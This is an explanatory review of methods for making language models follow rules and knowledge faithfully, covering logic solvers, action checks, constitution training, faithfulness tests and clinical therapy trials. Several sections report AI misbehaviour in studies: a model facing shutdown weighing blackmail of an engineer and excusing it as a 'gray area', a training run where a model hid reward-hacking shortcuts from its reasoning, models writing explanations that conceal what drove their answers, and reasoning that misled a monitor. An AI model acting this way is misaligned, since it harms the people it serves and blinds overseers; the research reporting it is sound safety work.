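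Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, translated each policy only once:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 turned the policy into a logic program and a list of the facts that the program needs.
2. For each question, another model filled in those facts, such as a bag's weight and the passenger's cabin, without seeing the policy.
3. A solver applied the program to the facts and returned the decision.

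Nair and colleagues tested this on RuleArena and on workplace rules, where the system must classify a situation as safe or unsafe. The table gives accuracy when the model reads the policy itself, followed by accuracy with the solver:

| Model | Airline | Tax | NBA | Workplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 → 100% | 7 → 31% | 25 → 48% | 95 → 96% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1 → 94% | 2 → 31% | 39 → 50% | 96 → 94% |
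| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 → 97% | 0 → 31% | 27 → 49% | 96 → 97% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 → 61% | 0 → 31% | 32 → 36% | 96 → 93% |

On the airline problems, the method was far more accurate and used about a tenth of the tokens. It also stayed accurate when Nair and colleagues reworded each question in six ways, for instance by adding misleading context or a frustrated tone. On these versions, GPT-OSS scored 98 percent with the solver and 27 percent without it.

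All four models scored exactly 31 percent on tax. Models of such different ability are unlikely to extract facts equally badly, so the problem is probably something they share, most likely the translated program. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their translations have gaps. In Xiao and Cai's test, GPT-6 Luna scored 80 percent by reading the forms directly, though their scoring allowed small numerical differences and Nair and colleagues' did not. A strong model with the original text can therefore beat a solver with an incomplete translation.

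The solver didn't help with the workplace rules because they require little logic. One rule forbids working under the influence of drugs or alcohol. The hard part is judging whether someone's behavior fits that description, and the language model has to do this before the solver receives any facts.

Code can also give the right result by accident. Xiao and Cai examined a program for the taxes of Alice, who supports her father, Bob. The law allows $2,000 for the taxpayer and $2,000 for each dependent, so Alice should get $4,000. The program counted Bob twice and left Alice out, which also makes $4,000. Its answer passed the test, but it would give a taxpayer with no dependents nothing instead of $2,000.

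### Checking each action before the model takes it

Some rules restrict what an agent may do instead of determining a number. A developer can enforce these rules by placing a program between the agent and its tools. If a shop's policy forbids canceling an order that has shipped, the program looks up the order and blocks the cancellation, even if the model fails to apply the rule.

A program can enforce a rule only if it can detect whether an action breaks it, and often it can't. TellOnce tried to turn 31 rules for coding agents into automatic checks. For 19 of them, the event that the program could observe did not reliably show whether the agent had complied, and the system correctly declined to write a check. It wrote checks for 11 of the other 12, and 8 of these, or about a quarter of the original 31, passed every test. The checks it wrote were accurate overall, with 3 errors in 176 trials.

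A language model can check more rules by judging whether an action fits a rule's meaning. TellOnce's version of this check was right on 45 of 48 examples in a separate test of six rules. But the checking model's verdicts are estimates, like the outputs of the model it supervises.

A check can also contain the wrong rule. In WorkArena++, another benchmark of office tasks, an agent must schedule requests no more than an hour apart. Xiao and Cai found that the program that checks the schedule allowed gaps of up to 24 hours. Even a correct check can only stop a bad action, so the model still has to find a good one.

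### Training the rules and their reasons into the model

Both remedies need someone to write down in advance which facts matter. Training could in principle prepare a model for situations nobody listed, but experts could then no longer inspect the rule the model uses. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The version published in January 2026, in *Claude's new constitution*, replaced a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some of the most dangerous cases.

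Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether training on reasons works better than training on behavior. They used fictional dilemmas in which a model can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, the model learns that its operators plan to shut it down and has information it could use to blackmail an engineer. The table gives the rate of misbehavior for Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over three such tests, after different kinds of training:

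| Training examples | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| The model resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more reasoning about the model's values | 3% |
| The model advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because the training differed so much from the test. In training, the model only gave advice in a chat, while in the test it was an agent with tools and faced the dilemma itself. The advice data was only 3 million tokens, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the test took about 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. That training also did not reduce misbehavior in a broader audit, where the model trained on advice did best.

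Claude produced the advice by rewriting each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution in its prompt. Without this rewriting, the misbehavior rate was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles can be more effective than demonstrating good behavior alone. The results fit this conclusion, but the rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

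Training on documents about the constitution, mixed with stories about AIs that behave well, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic ran these tests on its own models, mostly older and smaller ones, in a limited set of scenarios.

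Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AIs scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AIs.

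The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that training on a document will make a model act on it everywhere. These experiments also concerned broad values, and did not test whether explaining a baggage policy or a dosing guideline in training would help a model apply it to unfamiliar cases.

### Rules that are vague, conflict or miss the case

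Sometimes the rules allow more than one answer. American Airlines' policy gives some passengers a free bag, but in RuleArena it doesn't specify which bag is free. If the bags differ in weight, the total fee depends on which one is free. Nair and colleagues' solver found two or three permissible totals for 94 of the 300 airline problems. They told it to choose the lowest, but Xiao and Cai point out that this adds an aim that the policy doesn't state.

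Making vague rules concrete can help models follow them. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a method in which one step replaces conditions such as "when the contract is sufficiently large" with specific ones. On RuleArena's basketball problems, the method scored 35.9 percent with this step and 29.2 percent without it. However, a model that decides what "sufficiently large" means may be inventing policy.

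Large sets of rules also contain exceptions and priorities that interact. *RuleWeaver* (2026) tests how models reason about scenarios with 200 complex rules. The best score was 53.8 out of 100 when the rules came from one source and 50.3 when they came from several. The documents that AI companies write for their own models have similar problems. A stress test that Anthropic summarizes on its Alignment Science Blog used more than 300,000 queries and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities in these documents.

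More precise wording doesn't help with a case that nobody foresaw. The simple bleeding rule is precise, but it gives the wrong advice about diclofenac gel. If the rule came with its reason, a model could work out that the gel might be an exception because the body absorbs little of it. This is the main argument for explaining rules and leaving room for judgment.

A model can also use its judgment to excuse bad behavior. In Kutasov and colleagues' blackmail test, a model called its plan "an ethical gray area" and then decided that its goal was important enough to go ahead. A firm rule against blackmail would have left less room for this reasoning, and it would have been easier to check whether the model obeyed. A hospital could therefore split its rules between a program and a model. The program would block any dose above a fixed maximum, while the model could suggest that the gel may be an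 exception and leave the decision to a pharmacist.

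## Experiments that change the knowledge and watch the answer

A model with the bleeding rule in its prompt may still produce its warning about ibuprofen and warfarin from training alone. To find out what an answer depends on, researchers keep the question fixed, vary the knowledge, and check whether the answer changes.

If researchers delete a fact the model cited and the answer stays the same, the model didn't need that fact, and an explanation that gives it as the reason is unfaithful. If they insert a false fact and the answer changes to match it, the system will pass on errors from its source.

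### Why the two results pull against each other

Suppose a model answers the warfarin question purely from its prompt in a share *s* of cases. In the other cases it ignores the prompt and relies on its training, which always leads to a warning. A researcher tries three prompts:

| Rule in the prompt | Answer from the prompt | Answer from training | Overall share of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rule | Warning | Warning | 1 |
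| No rule | No warning | Warning | 1 − *s* |
| A false rule that the drugs are safe together | "Safe" | Warning | 1 − *s* |

Deleting the rule removes the warning in a share *s* of cases, and the false rule produces dangerous advice in the same share. If a developer trains the model to follow its source more closely and *s* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, the model's explanation that it relied on the rule is true far more often. But when the rule is wrong, 90 percent of patients get dangerous advice instead of 20 percent.

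This model follows rules without checking them, so the two numbers are equal. A model that could detect the false rule might reject it and still follow the correct one. Experiments can measure how well real models do this.

### Deleting a fact from a clinical graph

*AI safety in Clinical Knowledge graph*, a post on the Hugging Face forum, proposes a "structural alignment score" for deletion tests. A program removes one triple from a graph, such as "imatinib, inhibits, BCR-ABL" (imatinib is a leukemia drug, and BCR-ABL is the protein it blocks). It then compares the model's output probabilities before and after, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*:

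$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\tfrac12(P_i+Q_i)$$

The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. If a model warns about ibuprofen with 95 percent probability whether or not the rule is in the prompt, the divergence is 0. If deleting the rule cuts the probability of a warning from 95 to 5 percent, the divergence is about 0.71.

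The post reports scores near zero for existing systems that supply a graph to a language model. They kept naming BCR-ABL after the triple linking it to the drug was removed. Constrained decoding, which let the model name only the drug's neighbors in the graph, raised the score to about 0.94. That gain was nearly automatic, because removing the triple makes the program block the name regardless of what the model would otherwise output. The post is more useful for its idea than for its numbers, since it covers only five drugs and an old, small model, BioGPT.

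The example also shows why a high score isn't always desirable. Imatinib does inhibit BCR-ABL, so a model that keeps giving this answer after the deletion is correct, even though it is unfaithful to the graph.

*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, using records from 1,244 intensive care patients. For each patient, the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had to choose among five drugs the patient had received. The right answer was the drug that PrimeKG, the public medical graph, links in the relevant way to a condition in the patient's records, for instance as unsafe for people with that condition. The other four drugs were about equally common and had similar numbers of links, so a drug's popularity was little help in finding the answer.

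| Graph facts in the prompt | Right drug ranked first |
|---|---|
| The correct facts for each drug | 57.5% |
| The same facts, minus the one that decides the answer | 29.9% |
| Another drug's facts in place of the right drug's | 23.7% |
| Facts shuffled among the five drugs | 18.5% |
| None, and only the basic patient record | 29.3% |

Random guessing would score 20 percent. Deleting one fact removed nearly all the benefit of the graph, although almost all of the other text stayed in the prompt. These answers therefore depended on the fact itself rather than on the presence of medical vocabulary. Shuffling scored slightly worse than guessing, presumably because the deciding fact usually sat beside the wrong drug and the model chose that drug.

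The result is an average across patients. The model still chose the right drug for 29.9 percent of patients after the deletion, and some of those answers may not have depended on the fact at all. A deletion test on a single answer can also mislead when the prompt contains the same information twice. If Ana's prompt included both the bleeding rule and a pharmacist's note with the same warning, deleting either one would leave the answer unchanged, even if the model had used both.

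Du and colleagues repeated the test with a smaller model on 70 questions about participants in an Alzheimer's study. With the full facts, the model ranked a case with a contraindication in the graph above a case without one 86 percent of the time. This fell to 71 percent without the deciding fact and 56 percent without any graph facts. Deleting the deciding fact removed only about half of the benefit, so the remaining facts must also have helped. A simple program that looked up the match in PrimeKG scored 96 percent on the same kind of question, and its explanation would have been faithful by construction.

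Other tasks gave the opposite result. When the model estimated which intensive care patients would die, removing PrimeKG had no measurable effect on accuracy, but removing laboratory results clearly lowered it. If a hospital displayed the retrieved graph facts next to such an estimate, clinicians could easily conclude, probably wrongly, that the estimate was based on them.

Researchers can make the same kind of change to the facts about a patient. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) altered details in exam questions from MedQA and compared how much each detail affected a model's answers with how often the model mentioned it as a reason. In one question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs on arrival, although changing them had a measured effect of just 0.07. The patient's mental status had one of the largest effects on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations mentioned it only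 about 10 percent of the time. GPT-3.5's explanations were moderately faithful, and those of the newer models tested were less so. All of these models are now old, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a more capable model explains its answers more faithfully.

### Citations attached after the answer

Systems that retrieve text often cite documents to support each statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, but faithful only if the document also helped cause the model to make it.

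Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model can answer "Berlin" from its training, then look through the retrieved documents for one that agrees and cite it. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. They call this post-rationalization. It can also lead a model to cite a document about Berlin's nightlife just because the word "Berlin" appears in it.

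To test for this, they had Command R+, a model built for answering with citations, answer questions from Natural Questions using five retrieved passages. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and appended each one to a different document, where it had no context and supported nothing. Then they asked the question again. The model repeated the original phrase in 63 to 70 percent of its new answers, and among these, Wallat and colleagues counted how often it cited the altered document:

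| Document with the added phrase | Cited for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

If a document was already on the right subject, adding a bare phrase was often enough to get it cited. Wallat and colleagues overstate this result when they summarize it as unfaithful behavior in up to 57 percent of citations, because the figure comes from documents altered to provoke a bad citation and doesn't estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Some of the bad citations may also have come from the model misjudging whether the document supported the phrase, rather than from settling on the answer in advance.

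The setup also encouraged post-rationalization, because Cohere's prompt for Command R+ makes the model choose which documents to cite, write the answer without citations, and then write it again with citations. Other designs might do better, and the study tested only one model.

Du and colleagues checked the citations in their own system. On a set of questions from the Alzheimer's study, the model cited graph facts 85 times, and every one was in its prompt. After they removed the deciding fact, the model never cited it. This is good evidence that the model didn't invent citations, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the model could cite a real fact that had not influenced its answer, as Command R+ apparently did with documents.

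In 2025, Anthropic added hints about the answer to exam questions to test whether models would mention the hints in their written reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. A hint in the prompt works much like a retrieved fact, so a clinician reading such reasoning would usually not learn what had changed the answer.

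A newer analysis by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which Exame also describes, shows that this kind of test can exaggerate the problem. A hint can shape the steps of an argument without being named in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed because they didn't mention the hint counted as faithful by other measures. Similarly, a model can use a guideline without naming it, as when it asks about sleep because of the PHQ-9 questionnaire.

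### Inserting a false fact

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how models choose between their own knowledge and a document. It used 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, and replaced the correct answer in each document with values that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. It also included questions that a model got wrong without the document, since otherwise a model could get a perfect score by ignoring every document.

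The table shows how often six models from 2024 gave the document's answer in each situation:

| Model | Document right, model wrong on its own | Document wrong, model right on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 79% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

The abstract of *ClashEval* reports that models abandon correct knowledge over 60 percent of the time, but that figure applies to only two of the six models. Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, yet GPT-4o accepted wrong ones about twice as often as Claude Opus. A model can therefore get better at resisting false facts without getting worse at accepting true ones, so the trade-off in the warfarin example is weaker in practice.

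The models were less likely to accept a document's value when it was far from their own answer, and less likely to give up an answer to which they had assigned a high probability. Wu and colleagues used those probabilities to improve accuracy. But neither factor depends directly on whether the document is right. Part of the difference between the two columns may arise because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong.

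One example shows how this can fail. The question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference answer gave as 30 milligrams. On its own, GPT-4o answered 20. When the document gave 30, it accepted the correction. When the document gave 300, it went back to 20, but when the document gave 45, it answered 45. A model may reject a typing error that multiplies a dose by ten, yet accept a 50 percent overdose because it resembles an ordinary update.

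Newer models are not clearly less likely to repeat a false statement from the prompt. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false sentence before each of 450 simple questions, in the form "The director of Supercock is David Nutter. Who directed Supercock?" The correct answer is Gus Trikonis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. Many of the questions were obscure, so the models might have answered wrongly even without the false sentence. But on questions about popular subjects, four of the five models still gave the false answer at least 94 percent of the time.

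These figures are so high partly because of the prompt. A user who states a fact and immediately asks about it might well want that fact repeated, as in a reading exercise. Jeripity Venkata found that models followed the document nearly every time when told to rely only on it, but between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge.

Asking the model to answer before it saw the false sentence also helped. Claude then followed the sentence 85.1 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0 percent. In this version, models followed it less often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick did so on 85 percent of the questions about obscure subjects and 54 percent of those about popular ones. A hospital could likewise get the model's own answer before showing it the guideline, and send any disagreement to a pharmacist. But Jeripity Venkata inserted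 only false facts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that has already answered would also resist a correct update.

The work also suggests why earlier studies seemed to disagree. In a 2021 study, models kept the answers they had learned in training about 47 percent of the time, while in a later study they followed the document about 96 percent of the time. The 2021 study swapped one name for another in passages whose other details still fit the original name. The later study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. A false triple has few surrounding details that could expose it, so a model may find an error in a graph harder to detect than the same error in a carelessly altered article, though none of these experiments tested that comparison directly.

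### Whether the model mentions the conflict

A system doesn't have to settle every disagreement correctly if it tells the user about the disagreement. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested whether five recent models tell the user. They chose 86 hard exam questions in health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80 percent of the time. For each question, they had a language model write a convincing document supporting a wrong answer.

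When the prompt included the document, the models chose its answer in most cases. They also did so on one of two older test sets, but less often on the other, FaithEval, where the false claims are more blatant. Across all three sets, only about a third of the responses pointed out that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models warned users about them least often.

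Sometimes a model noticed the conflict but left it out of the short justification it gave the user. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict substantially more often in their reasoning, which chat products often hide, than in the justification. Claude mentioned it more often in the justification.

Models that pointed out the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. Firmer knowledge could explain both the objection and the correct answer, so a prompt asking models to point out conflicts might not fix the errors. Gemini and the Qwen model also sometimes pointed out the conflict and still gave the false answer.

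Luo, Rath and colleagues then embedded the false documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet or updating personal notes. They expected a well-designed model to be more careful when the stakes were higher, the subject was riskier or the document looked more official. None of the five models was more careful in every such comparison. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the others. GPT-5.4 usually did the task, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than the other models. For a drug leaflet, either response is better than repeating the error without comment, and a correction also gives the user a draft to work from.

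A wrong fact is easy to correct in a graph, but an expert first has to suspect that it is wrong. Du and colleagues sorted the facts in PrimeKG by whether they agreed with what doctors prescribe. Their model followed the facts that conflicted with prescribing as well as those that agreed with it. They conclude that tracing an answer to the graph does not establish that the answer is clinically correct.

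Their data suggest that such disagreements may be common. In 29.9 percent of 28,582 intensive care stays, laboratory results showed an organ problem that was missing from the coded diagnoses, and the patient received a drug that PrimeKG lists as contraindicated for that problem. Some of these prescriptions may have been mistakes. In others, doctors may have knowingly accepted the risk because the patient needed the drug, a reason the graph doesn't record. A system that treated every listed contraindication as a firm prohibition would flag about three in ten stays.

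### When the graph is incomplete or out of date

A deletion test also shows how a model might perform when its graph is incomplete. Du and colleagues' model performed about as badly with one crucial fact missing as it did with no graph at all. They had removed the fact deliberately and knew the right answer. In ordinary use, nobody would know that the fact was missing, and the prompt would still contain a long list of other, correct facts about the drug.

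A gap in the graph does less harm when the model can recall the missing fact. The model may have learned an interaction between familiar drugs in training, but a missing fact about a new drug is in neither the graph nor the training data. A model that answers only from the graph can't use what it learned elsewhere, so gaps harm its answers about familiar drugs too.

A model may not use the knowledge it receives, even when that knowledge is complete. On another set of questions, Du and colleagues' system retrieved the needed connection for 1,195 of the 1,199 questions whose correct answer was yes, but the model answered only 753 of those questions correctly. The survey *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents* (2026) describes faithful reasoning over a graph as an open problem, particularly when the graph is incomplete or the answer takes several steps.

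When guidelines change, either the graph or the model's training may be out of date. Suppose experts recently added the exception for diclofenac gel to the bleeding rule. If a hospital's graph has the new rule and the model learned the old one, the model should follow the graph. If the hospital hasn't updated its graph for five years, the model may have learned about the exception in training and should question the graph. Instructing the model to always follow the graph, or never to, gives the wrong result in one of these cases.

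A model can also contain both the old and new versions of a fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models sometimes gave an outdated fact even though they could give the newer one when prompted differently. In these cases, putting a date in front of the question produced the newer fact 61 to 81 percent of the time. This simple fix suggests that a grounding layer should store the date of each rule and include it in the prompt. However, the researchers applied it to cases they had already identified as outdated, and their method for finding such cases automatically did little better than chance on new subjects.

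The experiment concerned facts within the model, not a document or a clinical guideline. A revised guideline could be harder to handle, because changing one threshold may affect many connected recommendations. An old rule may also look plausible because it was once correct, so the clues that helped models reject an absurd dose would help little.

Someone with access to a graph could also exploit a model's obedience by planting false facts in it on purpose.

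### What happens when training targets the explanation

These tests can show that an explanation is unfaithful. An obvious response is to train the model to write better explanations, as CREST does by rewarding output that matches clinical knowledge. An accident at Google suggests how this could go wrong.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without properly doing the task, such as by writing a program that works only on the test cases. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

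According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the 61 percent refers to how often words related to such cheating appeared. Over the same period, signs of cheating in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, so the reasoning looked much cleaner although the behavior had become somewhat worse. If the number of shortcuts grew at that rate, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. The silent ones would have roughly quadrupled, while the ones that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

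In a comparable run where the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. The penalty may not have caused the increase in cheating, since a model can find more shortcuts as training continues. Google also observed this in a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

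Rewards for clinical explanations score a text by its content, so they too could change the wording without changing how the model reaches its conclusion. A reviewer would then see more references to the guideline and might wrongly infer that the model was following it more closely.

Google's penalty discouraged the model from admitting to behavior that still earned it points, which gave it a direct incentive to conceal that behavior. A reward for matching a guideline doesn't necessarily create that conflict. If the guideline usually leads to the right answer, using it may be the easiest way to produce both a good answer and a matching explanation. The danger is greater when training rewards answers that the guideline doesn't support. For example, many of PRIMATE's labels for loss of interest disagree with a clinical reading of the same posts. A model trained to reproduce those labels and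 justify them in clinical terms would have to invent some of its justifications.

Exame reports another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hints, even though the reward didn't depend on their explanations. Leaving explanations out of the reward therefore doesn't guarantee that they will be honest, though it avoids one known way of making them less honest.

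In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google states that it does not train directly against the programs that monitor its models' reasoning, or use their output as a training signal. It does this to keep the reasoning useful for detecting misbehavior. Google is concerned with agents that cheat, but a hospital that audits a model through its explanations has a similar interest.

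A misleading explanation can also do more harm than no explanation. According to Exame, the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's actions in a simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of the violations when it had only the actions, and 51 percent when it also had the full reasoning. The reasoning may have made the actions sound justified, but OpenAI has not disclosed why the checker did worse or how many records the test covered, and in other tests, reading the reasoning helped. A fluent reference to a guideline could mislead a clinician in the same way.

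Researchers could test directly whether rewarding a model for explanations that match a guideline teaches it only to cite the guideline. They would train two copies of a model on the same cases and reward only one for such explanations. Then they would change the guideline in the prompt, for example by raising the PHQ-9 threshold for moderate depression from 10 to 12, and ask both copies about patients who score 11. If the rewarded copy cites the guideline more often but changes its answers no more than the other copy does, it has learned only to cite the guideline.

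## Trials and expert ratings in mental health and medicine

A program can check whether a model named the right drug more easily than whether a therapy session went well. If a patient writes "I ruin everything", a good therapist might ask for a recent example or first acknowledge how painful the thought is. Researchers therefore ask clinicians to rate whole conversations, or follow patients to see who recovers. These measures can give different results, since a session can follow standard practice without the patient getting better.

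### A clinical layer around the model

Limbic, a company that sells mental health AI to health services, used both approaches in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) gave 227 people a live, unscripted session of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. They randomly assigned each person to a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model inside Limbic's "layer", or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two expert clinicians then rated the anonymous transcripts without knowing which kind of therapist had produced them.

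The participants were adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, and every session took place by text, according to Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial*. That article and Limbic's *Our Science* describe how the layer handles a message:

1. Software checks the message for danger signs, emotional state and clinical patterns. If the patient seems to be at risk, it can refer them to a person instead of letting the model reply.
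2. The layer guides the session through five stages: setting an agenda, gathering information, formulating the problem, carrying out an intervention and closing.
3. It adds relevant clinical information and instructions to the prompt.
4. The language model writes a reply.
5. The layer screens the reply for safety and can check whether the model followed the instructions.

Suppose a man writes that he lies awake worrying about losing his job. A plain model might offer sleep tips at once. If the session were still in the information stage, the layer could instead have the model ask what goes through his mind at night.

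The order of the stages is process knowledge, much like the ranked follow-up questions in Sheth and colleagues' work on anxiety. A blog post with a similar title, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* (2026), also lists "deterministic expert systems" that CBT clinicians wrote. But according to the post, the modules that choose an intervention have learned from patient interactions, and Limbic describes other parts as probabilistic machine learning models. Clinicians can't read those parts as they would a guideline. The layer is proprietary, so outsiders can't count its rules or switch them off to see what changes.

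### What the blinded ratings found

On the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT, the clinicians scored sessions with the layer an average of 43 percent higher than sessions with a plain model. They preferred the layer 83 percent of the time on criteria such as structure, clinical rationale and avoiding harm. This is much stronger evidence than the expert ratings in Roy and colleagues' study, because the layer was assigned at random and the raters didn't know which sessions used it.

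But a percentage gain doesn't show whether the sessions were good enough. The scale usually has 11 items worth up to 6 points each, and trainers often consider a therapist competent at a total of 40. A 43 percent gain would raise a score of 20 to about 29, which is still poor, but a score of 30 to about 43.

Part of the gain may also come from overlap between the layer and the scale, since the layer leads the model through an agenda and the scale gives points for setting an agenda and using the session's time well. CREST's BLEURT scores had a similar problem. The overlap is smaller here because the clinicians also rated empathy and other qualities that a fixed sequence of stages doesn't guarantee.

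The ratings also don't show which part of Limbic's layer helped, because the clinician-written rules, the trained models and the screening of replies were either all present or all absent. A developer would want to know how well a good prompt works alone. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, put professional therapy strategies in a model's prompt and found that it behaved more like a therapist. Without those strategies, the model tended to diagnose and give advice too early. Limbic's layer would be worth adding if it clearly outperformed a prompt like this one.

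Rollwage and colleagues report that the layer helped all four models equally. If about 200 people talked with a model and random assignment split them evenly, each model had only about 25 sessions with the layer and 25 without. Samples that small could hide a sizable difference in how much the layer helped each model. All four models are also old now. In Orzechowski and colleagues' experiments, an ontology helped a weak model far more than a strong one, and the same could be true of a clinical layer.

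### The comparison with human therapists

In its announcement of the results, *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Limbic reported that 74.3 percent of the AI sessions scored higher than the top 10 percent of human sessions. But according to Emora Health, the human group consisted of six therapists and 26 sessions. The top 10 percent is therefore only two or three sessions, so one unusually good or bad conversation could change that threshold considerably.

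Six therapists are also too few to represent a profession. Each held four or five sessions on average, and sessions with the same therapist tend to be similar, so the 26 sessions provide less information than sessions with 26 different therapists would. The therapists had to work by text chat, which puts someone who relies on a patient's face and tone of voice at a greater disadvantage than a language model.

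The participants rated the AI and human sessions about the same. Limbic calls these ratings "statistically indistinguishable", which is a weaker claim than it may appear. With 26 people in one group and around 100 in another, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

$$2.8\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{26}+\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx 0.6$$

standard deviations. Many researchers would call a difference of that size moderate, so patients could have a real preference for one kind of therapist that the trial missed.

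The setting may also have affected the results. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support LLM Performance in Psychotherapy* reports an objection from the neuroscientist Michael Halassa that the participants knew they were evaluating agents and had not come for care. A volunteer who agrees to discuss a worry for one session is probably easier to lead through five stages than a patient who arrives late, changes the subject and doubts that therapy can work.

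Results were less favorable in a study of 65 university students, who each had one 30-minute session with a chatbot that followed the stages of CBT. PsyPost reports that the chatbot could conduct a basic session but struggled to adapt to individual needs. The study excluded anyone with severe distress or a diagnosed disorder, so the students had only mild to moderate problems, such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations. A model can follow an expert-written sequence to the usual next step, but it needs judgment to recognize when a patient needs something else.

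### Recovery among people who used the app

Rollwage and colleagues also analyzed 19,674 conversations from 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Some users were members of the public in North America, and others were patients of NHS Talking Therapies, a British public service, who used the app alongside treatment from a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52 percent of the users with the highest exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with lower exposure. Roughly 800 users had tracked symptoms, according to the blog post, so chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

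The trouble is that nobody assigned the exposure at random. The layer does little during open conversation and most during structured therapy sessions, so users raise their own exposure by choosing structured sessions. People who do that may be more motivated or less ill. Suppose, for illustration, that motivated users recover 60 percent of the time and other users 25 percent, and that the layer makes no difference to either. If 76 percent of the high-exposure users and 22 percent of the others are motivated, the recovery rates will be

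$$0.76\times60+0.24\times25\approx 52\%,\qquad 0.22\times60+0.78\times25\approx 33\%$$

A layer with no effect could produce the rates that Limbic observed. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who feel worse may stop opening the app. If motivation raises both exposure to the layer and recovery, the data will show the same pattern that Limbic presents as a "dose–response relationship", in which more exposure goes with more recovery.

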